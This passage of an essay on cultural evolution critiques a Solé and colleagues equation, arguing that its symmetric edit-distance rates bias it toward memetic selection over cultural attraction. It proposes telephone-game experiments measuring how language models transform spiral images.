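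The general equation doesn't require selection. If all memes spread equally well, the selection term disappears and only the changes that occur during transmission remain, as in the folktale village. The equation could therefore describe cultural attraction as well as memetics.

Solé and colleagues introduce an assumption that favours memetics when they specify the rates. They suggest basing them on how similar two memes are, measured for example by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. That number is the same in both directions, so two memes that spread equally well eventually become equally common, even if one starts with a large lead. If spirals remained more common than other symbols, a researcher using this version of the model would have to conclude that spirals are better at spreading, because it excludes the possibility that language models turn other images into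 spirals more often than the reverse.

Telephone-game experiments could supply more realistic rates. Researchers could start some chains with spirals and others with different images, then count how often models change spirals into other images and other images into spirals. They would then know how common spirals should become without selection, and would need to invoke an advantage in spreading only if spirals were more common than that.
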